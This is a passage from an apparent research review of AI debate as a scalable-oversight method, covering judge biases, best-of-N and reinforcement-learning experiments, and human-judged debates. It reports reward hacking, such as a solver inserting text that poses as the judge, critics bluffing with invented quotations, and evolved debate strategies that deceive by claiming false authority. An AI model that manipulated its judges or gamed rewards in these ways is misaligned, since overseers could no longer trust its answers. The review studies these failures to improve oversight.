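These biases make the best-of-N result more surprising. GPT-4-Turbo was both the scoring model and the judge, so selecting the highest-scoring arguments could easily have exploited its biases, yet accuracy rose. When Khan and colleagues used a different scoring model, accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with the debaters' ratings. They attributed this to differences in which arguments persuaded the two models. However, choosing among 32 drafts is fairly mild optimization, so the result is weak evidence of what a debater would learn from thousands of rounds of training against the same judge.

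Some simple measures made the judge more accurate. Taking the majority of several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts on each debate raised accuracy by four percentage points, although the same method lowered accuracy slightly in consultancies. Showing the model a few judged debates first raised accuracy by about six points. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo on the correct verdicts also helped, but training it to imitate human judges' reasoning made it a worse judge.

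Newer judges still have these problems. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that stronger models showed less bias towards position and length but still had some, and that polling the same judge repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated. In the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, Haiku favoured whichever debater spoke second in nearly every pairing when the debaters took turns. Having them speak simultaneously removes that advantage.

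Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about level. The researchers suspected that extra rounds helped the incorrect side because the correct side kept missing its best quotations. They still used three rounds so that each debater could attack in the second and defend itself in the third. Letting a model judge question the debaters also lowered accuracy. In consultancies, however, accuracy rose with more rounds, perhaps because asking questions made the judge less deferential.

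This fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that rebuttal will expose lies. Much of the benefit on QuALITY may come from giving the judge an opening argument for each side.

### From one task to nine

When Khan and colleagues presented their paper on an online forum, a reader objected that the abstract overstated the result. The abstract said that debate consistently helps models and people answer questions, but didn't mention that this came from one dataset, with debaters who had read a text that the judge had not. Another reader worried that people working on AI policy might see only the words "Leads to More Truthful Answers" in the title and conclude that persuasive AI is good in general, and suggested changing "leads" to "led". The first reader thought the title was basically fine, since titles have little room for caveats.

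One of the researchers replied that they had tried to keep the abstract short and accurate, and promised to add caveats. The current abstract names QuALITY, but the title is unchanged. The researcher also agreed that debate needed tests in other domains, and conceded that human debaters who knew their judge was a model might try strange adversarial strategies. The researcher added that it would not be very surprising if these strategies broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy.

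Khan and colleagues tested debates in which one model played every role and no text was hidden from the judge. They reported in an appendix that these debates beat the model's own answers on only one of ten benchmarks, TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

Kenton and colleagues ran the broader test in 2024, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters saw a text that the judge did not. These were yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, graduate-level science questions with an expert's explanation, and QuALITY. In five others, the debaters and judge saw the same material. These covered general knowledge, school mathematics, logic, common misconceptions, and the science questions without the explanation. The ninth task used images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models of varying ability judged.

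Debate beat consultancy on all three kinds of task. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is a harder test, and there the result depended on the judge and on whether a text was hidden:

| Judge | Debate against answering alone, text hidden | Debate against answering alone, nothing hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
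| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the image task, Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well with debate as it did alone. On tasks with a hidden text, every judge did best when it could read the text.

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so their arguments gave it little new information when it could see everything the debaters saw. They also suspect that developers train models much more to answer questions than to judge debates.

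Their reading of failed debates supports that suspicion. In 11 of the 12 logic questions they examined that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge didn't act on it. In debates with human judges, by contrast, Khan and colleagues had found that errors usually came from a weak case by the correct side. More persuasive debaters can fix that problem, but they may do little to help a judge who can't follow a good argument.

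Kenton and colleagues then rated the persuasiveness of five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without best-of-4. All five were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer. On the hidden-text tasks, this advantage grew slightly with the debaters' ratings, and the judge became more accurate. On tasks with no hidden text, the advantage showed no clear trend, and judge accuracy differed little between debaters.

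Choosing the best of four drafts (best-of-4) appeared to raise Gemini 1.5 Pro's Elo rating without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign, because best-of-N is meant to stand in for training. Their version differed from the original in that the debater's own model compared the drafts and chose among only four. The debaters in the Elo comparison also made only opening speeches, so they could not rebut each other. Despite these limitations, the researchers concluded that the 2024 result on QuALITY may not generalise robustly to other tasks.

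### When the model chooses its side

Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the model argued for the answer it would have given anyway. In open consultancy, the judge mostly agreed with the consultant, whether the consultant was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge caught many more of the model's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers. Open consultancy gave higher accuracy on the hidden-text tasks, and the two formats were about equally accurate on the others.

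Whether adding an opponent helps the judge depends on how often the advising model is right. As an invented example, suppose that a judge accepts a lone adviser's answer 95% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. With an opponent present, the judge accepts 88% of the adviser's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If the adviser is right on 90% of questions, the judge scores 86% without the opponent and 83% with one. If the adviser is right on only 60%, the judge scores 59% without the opponent and 69% with one. The example shows why an opponent helps most on questions where the model is unreliable, which is also where people most need protection from its persuasiveness.

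### Newer debaters and judges

Experiments with stronger models have not settled whether debate helps when no information is hidden from the judge. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, reading debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the changes for GPT-4o and two Gemini models were not significant either. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, no better than chance.

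Carro and colleagues also instructed some judges to start with a true or a false general belief about the topic. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate tended to entrench whichever belief the judge had. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% for judges with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% for those with the false belief. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate helped the misinformed judges, raising their accuracy from 4% to 20%.

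Using panels of models as judges did not reliably improve accuracy. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy, mostly because well-informed majorities gave in to the third judge. Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed different models, raising accuracy from 58% to 64%. This fits the argument that a panel's diversity matters more than its size.

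*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* partly explains when debate works. On programming and logic problems with no hidden information, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked less after the critic had spoken.

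These newer experiments show whether debate helps with a particular set of models, but none of them varied how persuasive the debaters were to measure the effect on judge accuracy.

### Selecting for persuasion or for truth

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, varied what debaters were selected for. They evolved written debating strategies, which they gave to a model as instructions. They started with 35 strategies in seven families, including rational argument, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, they dropped the lower-ranked half of each family and had a model write variations on the rest. As a check, they reversed the selection in one family, keeping its worst strategies.

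In one version of the experiment, the researchers kept strategies that won debates. In the other, they rated pairs of strategies by how often the judge answered correctly after hearing them, which required an answer key. All the debates used QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see, and Qwen2.5 models filled every role.

Reedi and colleagues were mainly interested in generalisation, which they measured as the drop in judge accuracy from the questions used for selection to new ones. Their headline figure is that selecting for persuasion made this drop up to 13.94 percentage points smaller than selecting for truth. That figure comes from the smallest model with only three questions, where one question is worth a third of the score. With 100 questions the differences were much smaller:

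| Model size (parameters) | Advantage of persuasion, 3 questions | Advantage of persuasion, 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 13.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 32 billion | 1.8 points | −1.6 points |
| 72 billion | 9.7 points | 3.2 points |

Selecting for persuasion did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of model size and question set. This is not very surprising, because that selection never used the answer key and so could not overfit to it. Still, the strategies selected for persuasion often matched or beat the others on new questions, which matters when there is no answer key to select with.

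The study also found a correlation of 0.89 between a strategy's Elo rating and the judge's accuracy on new questions. That test used the smallest model and ten questions, and it included the family that Reedi and colleagues deliberately kept bad. Incoherent debaters lose and confuse the judge, so including them probably strengthened the correlation.

In a run with 100 questions, rational strategies improved fastest and led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. The deceptive strategies began with blunt instructions such as "You lie" and ended with instructions to pose as the leading authority on the topic and stress an overwhelming consensus among experts. The instructions Reedi and colleagues published for debaters and judges don't mention a quotation checker, which may have made such bluffing easier. They concluded that developers should not select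 for persuasion alone, because it can reward deception, and proposed also selecting for truth wherever an answer key exists.

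## Experiments that trained models to win debates

Best-of-N can only choose among drafts the model would have written anyway. If a trick that fools the judge turns up in one draft out of 10,000, a debater that writes 32 drafts has about a 0.3% chance of including it. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to produce whatever scored well. Once the trick earns a reward, the model uses it slightly more often and earns more rewards, and it may end up using the trick in nearly every answer.

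A model that learns to impress a judge with a confident tone can probably do so on questions it has never seen, because the same tone will impress that judge in both algebra and geometry. Learning to solve one geometry problem doesn't help much with algebra. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues found that skill at earning a judge's approval carried over to new problems better than skill at getting the right answer. The difference was larger when they cut the training set to a fifth of its size. The best-of-N results of 2024, in which judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, might therefore not hold for debaters trained to win.

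### Early attempts with hidden stories

In a 2023 research update for the AI developer Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan reported training versions of Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds. The more strongly the judge preferred one answer, the more the training rewarded the winning argument and penalized the losing one.

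The debaters became more persuasive, by about 100 Elo points according to the slides *Alignment Workshop 2023* (2023). Judge accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but this rise came from training the judge on the correct answers, which Radhakrishnan was doing at the same time. For any one version of the judge, stronger debaters made no clear difference to accuracy. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models of the time were too weak for the effect to show.

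In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to find the effect with a judge that stayed fixed while the debaters trained. They used a small open model, Llama 3 8B, in two-round debates about QuALITY stories. At each turn, the debater in training wrote two speeches, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from each. The judge's final confidence showed which speech had worked better, and the training made the model favour that one without revealing which answers were correct.

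After this self-play training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive, winning about 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. The coin flip that assigns their answers doesn't explain the lack of improvement, because they never won much more than half the time. Their initial win rate was low partly because Arnesen and colleagues had trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts. Without that training, it sided with the consultant 72% of the time.

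The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had at the start. The consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, judge the same models. Its verdicts on the models' relative strength had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants, so the consultants had apparently learned to please one particular judge. Radhakrishnan's debaters, unlike Arnesen's, quoted about the same amount throughout their training. This difference fits the idea that persuasive debaters help judges by finding more evidence, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

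Rebuttal seems to have contributed little, since double consultancy came within two points of debate. The training also didn't test the judge very hard, because the debater was probably too limited to find the judge's subtler weaknesses. In one published transcript, the fully trained debater gets stuck in the middle of a quotation and repeats "It's not big, but" dozens of times.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

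Kenton and colleagues used much more capable models. The earlier researchers wanted the judge to pick the right answer, but Kenton and colleagues wanted to train a model to give right answers itself, using a judge less able than the model. After training, they keep only the model's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the accuracy of that first answer matters most.

The study uses proposer-critic debate on competition mathematics. The solver works through a problem in private and then writes a solution for the judge. The critic reads the solution and replies in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct. The solver's reward is r, the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's is 1 − r.

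One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both solver and critic and learns from both roles. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers don't train. The judge can solve about 67% of the problems itself. The solver starts slightly below that and soon overtakes it.

The solver doesn't have to defend an assigned false answer, as some debaters did in the QuALITY experiments. But the critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one.

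For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained a solver with no critic. The judge read its solution alone and the reward was again r, which makes this one-player baseline a form of open consultancy turned into a training method. They also trained a solver on the true answers, to estimate the best result that any judge could allow. These were the highest accuracies each method reached on problems outside the training set:

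| Source of the reward | Peak solver accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training on the true answers beat the baseline by 4.7 points and debate beat it by 2.1, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. The 45% figure is less reliable than it looks because the 77.3% comes from a single training run. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their statistics overstate the certainty of the 2.1-point lead by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent.

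### Why a steady judge matters more than two points

Comparing peak accuracies makes the baseline, which had no critic, look better than it would be in practice. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising, a pattern called reward hacking. A developer without an answer key would have no reason to stop training at the peak. With a critic, accuracy climbed more slowly but then stayed near its peak, so stopping late lowered it only slightly.

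The difference lay in the judge's verdicts, which Kenton and colleagues tracked with the Matthews correlation coefficient. The coefficient is 1 when the verdicts always match the truth and about 0 when they are unrelated to it. Judge accuracy could have hidden the problem. If a solver is right on 75% of problems, a judge that accepts every solution is 75% accurate, but its verdicts carry no information and its coefficient is 0. The coefficient fell steadily during training in the baseline but held up for much longer with a critic.

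The lone solver learned to add comments to its solutions that posed as the words of the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver that faced a critic did not learn to do this, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

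Slower training may explain some of the delay in reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Both changes would make the solver slower to learn tricks as well as mathematics. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how long a solver trained alone at the slower rate would have taken to start reward hacking.

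Kenton and colleagues also tried simpler remedies. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions from the same solver made reward hacking faster, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and didn't prevent the decline. Preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and the researchers concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver.

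In another test, they instructed the solver to give wrong answers. At first it complied, and sometimes revealed this by mentioning the instruction in its solution. It then learned during training to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as before, with or without a critic. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. An instruction is probably much easier to train away than a tendency to deceive acquired in earlier training.

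### What the critics learned

The stable results depended on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote increasingly long replies and soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards length, and solver accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. But a short limit also restrains an honest critic, which may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

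Even with the limit, the critics did not always argue fairly. They conceded often at the start of training but rarely by the end. They made some good points about skipped steps, but they also quibbled over the wording of problems, used emphatic formatting and demanded that the judge reject the solution. Training produced the same behaviour whether they were instructed to put the truth above winning and confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against the solution, because the reward was the same.

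The critics behaved worse when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues took away the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critics then mostly bluffed, including by inventing quotations from the solution. The judge had the solution and could have checked the quotations, but it was easily swayed. A quotation checker like the one in the QuALITY experiments might catch some of this bluffing.

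Letting the solver reply to the critique helped the weakened judge considerably. With the extra turn, solver accuracy came close to that of a two-turn debate with the normal judge, even though the solver's replies were full of shouting and accusations too. The judge seemed to give the mathematics more weight again. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal had shown no benefit.

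Kenton and colleagues tested whether the critics could have done better if training had rewarded them for being right. They froze the solver and used the answer key to reward the critic. The critic learned to judge whether a solution was correct reasonably well when that was its only task, but improved only slowly when it had to get the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict. In either case, the critic's knowledge wasn't the main obstacle, because it could recognise wrong answers well before it could convince the judge they were wrong.

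Kenton and colleagues are not very concerned about critics that lie. They compare the ideal critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, whose arguments serve the process even when the client is guilty. They ultimately care only that the solver's first answer is correct. That position is reasonable if the critic is used only during training. It would not work for a tool that shows people the debate itself, because users would then read the critic's lies.

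### Better answers from a judge that gets worse

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* and got a more troubling result. Their solver and critic, both copies of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, debated the harder questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. One judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the other was the same model as the debaters.

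Solver accuracy rose in every run. With the weaker judge, debate did better than a lone solver and worse than training on true answers, as the researchers had predicted. With the stronger judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart, since that judge could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly at the start.

But in the version with four turns, the weaker judge's verdicts got sharply worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack everything in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake. It also learned to agree with the solver in its first reply and attack it in its last. The stronger judge's verdicts also got worse, but more slowly and by less.

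A solver can learn from a judge that often rejects correct solutions. Wells and colleagues compared the reward for each solution with the average for eight attempts at the same problem, so only the differences between attempts mattered. In an invented example, the solver is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 20% of its correct solutions and 5% of its wrong ones. The judge is then right only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Training still favours correct solutions because their average reward is 0.20, compared with 0.05 for wrong ones.

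This suggests that a critic that exploits the judge does less damage than a solver that does. A critic that attacks everything lowers the reward for right and wrong solutions alike, so much of the effect cancels out. When the solver fools the judge, training reinforces the answer that contains the trick. But a critic that wins every time leaves no differences in reward to learn from, which may partly explain why accuracy collapsed in Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits.

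The two teams disagree about why their results differ. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, under which the critic always gains from a rejection, gets no reward for honesty, and has the last word. They expect similar behaviour with other models and tasks. Kenton and colleagues point instead to the choice of models and problems. The Qwen model could already solve and judge most of the easier MATH problems, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting each piece of text, including its private reasoning, to 768 tokens, or somewhat under 600 words. Kenton and colleagues' own models still had plenty to learn about both solving and criticising.

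| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems | Hard for the starting model | Mostly within the starting model's ability |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model |
| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Last speaker in the main version | Critic | Critic |
| Judge's verdicts during training | Stable for much longer than in the baseline | Increasingly rejected correct solutions |
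| Solver accuracy | Rose, then held | Rose |

The rules that Wells and colleagues blame can't be the whole explanation, because Kenton and colleagues used the same rules in their main experiment and the judge stayed accurate. But the preliminary runs without word limits went much as Wells and colleagues would have predicted, so the tight limit may explain more of the difference than the harder problems do. Changing the word limit while keeping the models and problems the same would settle the question, but neither team has done this.

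Wells and colleagues describe their results as signs of life. The published curves come from a single random seed, and the team put more work into the debate prompts than into the lone solver's prompts. They suggest penalising a critic when the solver can show that its criticism was spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would make the game robust or whether subtler exploits would keep appearing.

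### Does the critic need to get better?

If training mainly teaches critics to bluff, a developer might prefer to leave the critic untrained. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) examined how improving each player affects the debate, without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique, and a weaker open model judged the results. The researchers could imitate a stronger solver by favouring the solutions the judge rated highest, and a stronger critic by favouring the most damaging critiques. They intended this as a cheap way to test debate rules before training, but each question cost about $500, twice what Wells and colleagues paid for a 100-step training run with their smaller model.

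The experiments used 28 questions from three areas: programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the Lean language. On the programming questions, picking the solutions that the judge rated highest without a critique made the answers less accurate, which is a small-scale form of reward hacking. Adding a critic reversed this effect and also helped on the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped further on the programming questions and puzzles but hurt on the proofs. Letting the solver think for longer, to match the extra text of a debate, worked better than debate on the proofs but did not produce the same gains on programming and puzzles.

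Making the critic stronger, however, had no measurable effect on accuracy in any of the three areas. A follow-up analysis posted with the study suggests why. Sampling many critiques helped a lot by averaging out the judge's reactions to ordinary criticism, but very little by finding the one most damaging critique, except possibly on programming questions with a rebuttal.

One of the programming examples shows what a stronger critic can add and what can go wrong. The problem asks how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a network with several branches. The solver guessed a formula from the single worked example it was given. For a network with two branches of length one, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6 for this case and concluded that the formula happened to match. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique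 gave the true value as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

Arcadia Alignment presents the stronger critique as a successful counterexample. The formula is wrong, but the critique's number is wrong too. The first move reaches the end of one branch, and getting from there to the end of the other takes four more moves on average, so the correct value is 5. A confident but incorrect calculation led the judge to the right verdict. A similar critique could presumably have persuaded the judge to reject a correct solution.

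The finding that a stronger critic adds nothing conflicts with the view of Kenton and colleagues that the critic must train alongside the solver. Both could be right, because a solver that trains for thousands of steps against an unchanging critic has time to learn what that critic misses, while choosing among a few dozen drafts doesn't let a solver learn from one question to the next. Gould and colleagues don't regard the question as settled, and say a better critic may start to matter only once the solver has begun to exploit the ordinary one. To save money, they also had to do without private reasoning for the debaters, so their critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious.

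### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

All of these experiments used simple rules that aren't guaranteed to reward the truth. Prover-estimator debate, in which one player assigns probabilities to the other's subclaims, does have such guarantees in theory, and Guan and Hou tried to train models to play it with QuALITY stories. The prover and estimator started as copies of a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and the researchers later tried versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters. A much stronger model, either GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the final claim.

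The estimator and the prover learned very little. Guan and Hou trained the estimator directly on whether the subclaims were true, but its accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, it gave every subclaim a close to 50% chance of being true, although it could read the whole story. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou report degenerate strategies, including exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, but the training curves mostly show that the prover hardly changed.

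Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty in theory and still give models no workable way to learn it in training. They call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. Their results don't support that stronger claim well, because the models could barely carry out the basic steps of the protocol, and Guan and Hou list small models and shallow debates among their limitations. Training the largest version for 120 rounds took four days on their hardware. They also say the result doesn't refute the theory. They propose starting again in stages, first making sure that the checking model gives consistent verdicts, then training the estimator on its own until its probabilities are reliable, and only then training the prover against it.

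## Human judges of AI debates on questions with known answers

The judges in the training experiments were all models. Human judges get bored and often hold opinions before a debate begins, but in the experiments by Khan and colleagues they were more accurate than any of the model judges. Human judges are expensive, so the studies that use them are small. Nearly all of these studies compare debate with another format without varying how persuasive the debaters are.

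### Two null results

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to argue for answers to QuALITY questions. About half of the answers were wrong. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, so they had a reason to defend wrong answers well. The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They had 90 seconds for each question and could look through the story in that time.

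The workers rotated through three versions of the task: the story alone, the story with the excerpts for both answers, and the story with the excerpts and the arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the excerpts, and adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy. Workers who said they had read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they had ignored them. A quarter said they mistrusted the arguments.

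This was double consultancy, since neither writer saw the other's argument. Parrish and colleagues thought that judges might need rebuttals, so for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) they hired ten writers to attack the existing arguments. The judges were the better half of 32 freelancers, and they had five minutes for each judgement.

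One of these questions asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some passengers. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quotes the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and argues that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The opposing writer points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This rules out the wrong answer, but a quotation can't prove that something is absent from a story, so the judge has to trust the opposing writer or check the story.

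After reading both rounds, judges chose the correct answer 72% of the time, chose the wrong one 21% of the time, and otherwise abstained. Judges who saw only the story and the excerpts were right 75% of the time and wrong 17% of the time. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it nearly disappeared when Parrish and colleagues changed the payments so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure.

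Both studies were a hard test for debate because the judges could search the story and already had excerpts chosen by an advocate for each side. The arguments had to add something to that evidence. Khan and colleagues later saw a similar pattern with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was much more accurate when the debaters could only quote the story than when they could also argue about it.

### Debaters from a university team

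Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and used more skilled debaters. Their 19 participants, who both debated and judged, included 12 members of New York University's debate team and 6 researchers on the project. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. Judges competed on a leaderboard. Their score rose with the probability they gave the correct answer, fell sharply for confident mistakes, and fell slightly with each extra round.

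Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Because some questions were ambiguous, the researchers estimated that even a judge who had read the story would score only about 92.5%. Judges did better in debates even though debates were shorter (2.7 rounds on average, against 4.0) and revealed less of the story (3.5%, against 5.8%). Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate gains credibility when an informed opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant must support everything with quotations.

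The researchers also ran debates and consultancies in which GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were 78% accurate in debates and 80% accurate in consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 was not a good debater. In its debates, 35% of the text it quoted repeated its earlier quotes, compared with 3% for the human debaters.

GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges reached the right verdict 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant was defending the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it was defending the right one. Its poor arguments for wrong answers gave them away, and judges still had doubts when it argued for right ones. Human consultants defending the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Consultancy with GPT-4 may therefore have looked safe only because GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges.

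The average judge in the human debates got a better leaderboard score than someone would get by answering 50% and stopping immediately. The average judge in the other three conditions scored worse than that, despite being right at least 74% of the time, because confident mistakes and extra rounds lowered the score.

Some of the errors in debates look easy to fix. In a third of the errors, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters had no chance to respond. In almost half, the debater with the correct answer had missed useful evidence.

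This setting is fairly favourable to debate, because the judges knew the debaters' tricks from having used them and learned the correct answer after every session. The comparison also wasn't perfectly controlled. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy format until June, and the group of participants changed in between.

### Trained judges and model debaters

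GPT-4-Turbo was a better debater than the previous year's GPT-4, at least with best-of-16. Khan and colleagues tested it on human judges recruited through Pareto, an annotation company. They started with 30 people and kept 21, using agreement between judges and the quality of their explanations to select them rather than the answer key. The judges practised on seven batches of questions over five weeks. The test then took four weeks and produced 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

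The judges were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, but they answered a separate set of 24 questions, so their accuracy is less directly comparable. Debate's advantage over consultancy is better supported, and it also appeared in every practice batch that included both formats.

In half of the debates, the judge could comment and ask questions after each round, while the other half were fixed transcripts. Judges were equally accurate in both formats. This surprised the researchers, because a judge can use questions to direct the debaters to whatever is unclear. An unanswered question contributed to only 5% of the wrong verdicts in debates, whereas a poor choice of quotations by the side defending the correct answer contributed to 67%. A judge who hasn't read the story may not know which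 question would bring out the missing quotation.

Judges' confidence matched their accuracy more closely in debates than in consultancies. In the fixed debates, judges gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Pooling six judges' verdicts on a question and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy to as much as 98%.

These are the best results so far with human judges of model debates, and they depend on checkable evidence. In a mid-project survey, 81% of the judges who replied said they mostly relied on quotations to decide.

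### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already disagreed, whereas readers of obscure science fiction have no stake in the answer. Its 68 judges were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. They judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts determined the correct answers by checking the claims against journal articles.

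Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim for three rounds, citing scientific sources, and the judge could question them. The researchers collected 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and judges gave an answer before and after each one:

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
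| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Overall, judges were ten percentage points more accurate after debates than after consultancies, a significant difference. Among sceptics the gap was 4.7 points and not significant (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, although Rahman and colleagues report that the benefit was greatest for people with mainstream views. The groups differed in their response to consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. That contrast is uncertain, because a direct test of whether debate's advantage over consultancy differed between the groups was not significant (p = 0.13).

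Sceptics seem to have been less willing to change their answers. When judges started with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, 61% of sceptics kept their answer, compared with 40% of mainstream judges. Sceptics were also slightly less likely to give up a wrong answer when the consultant argued for the right one.

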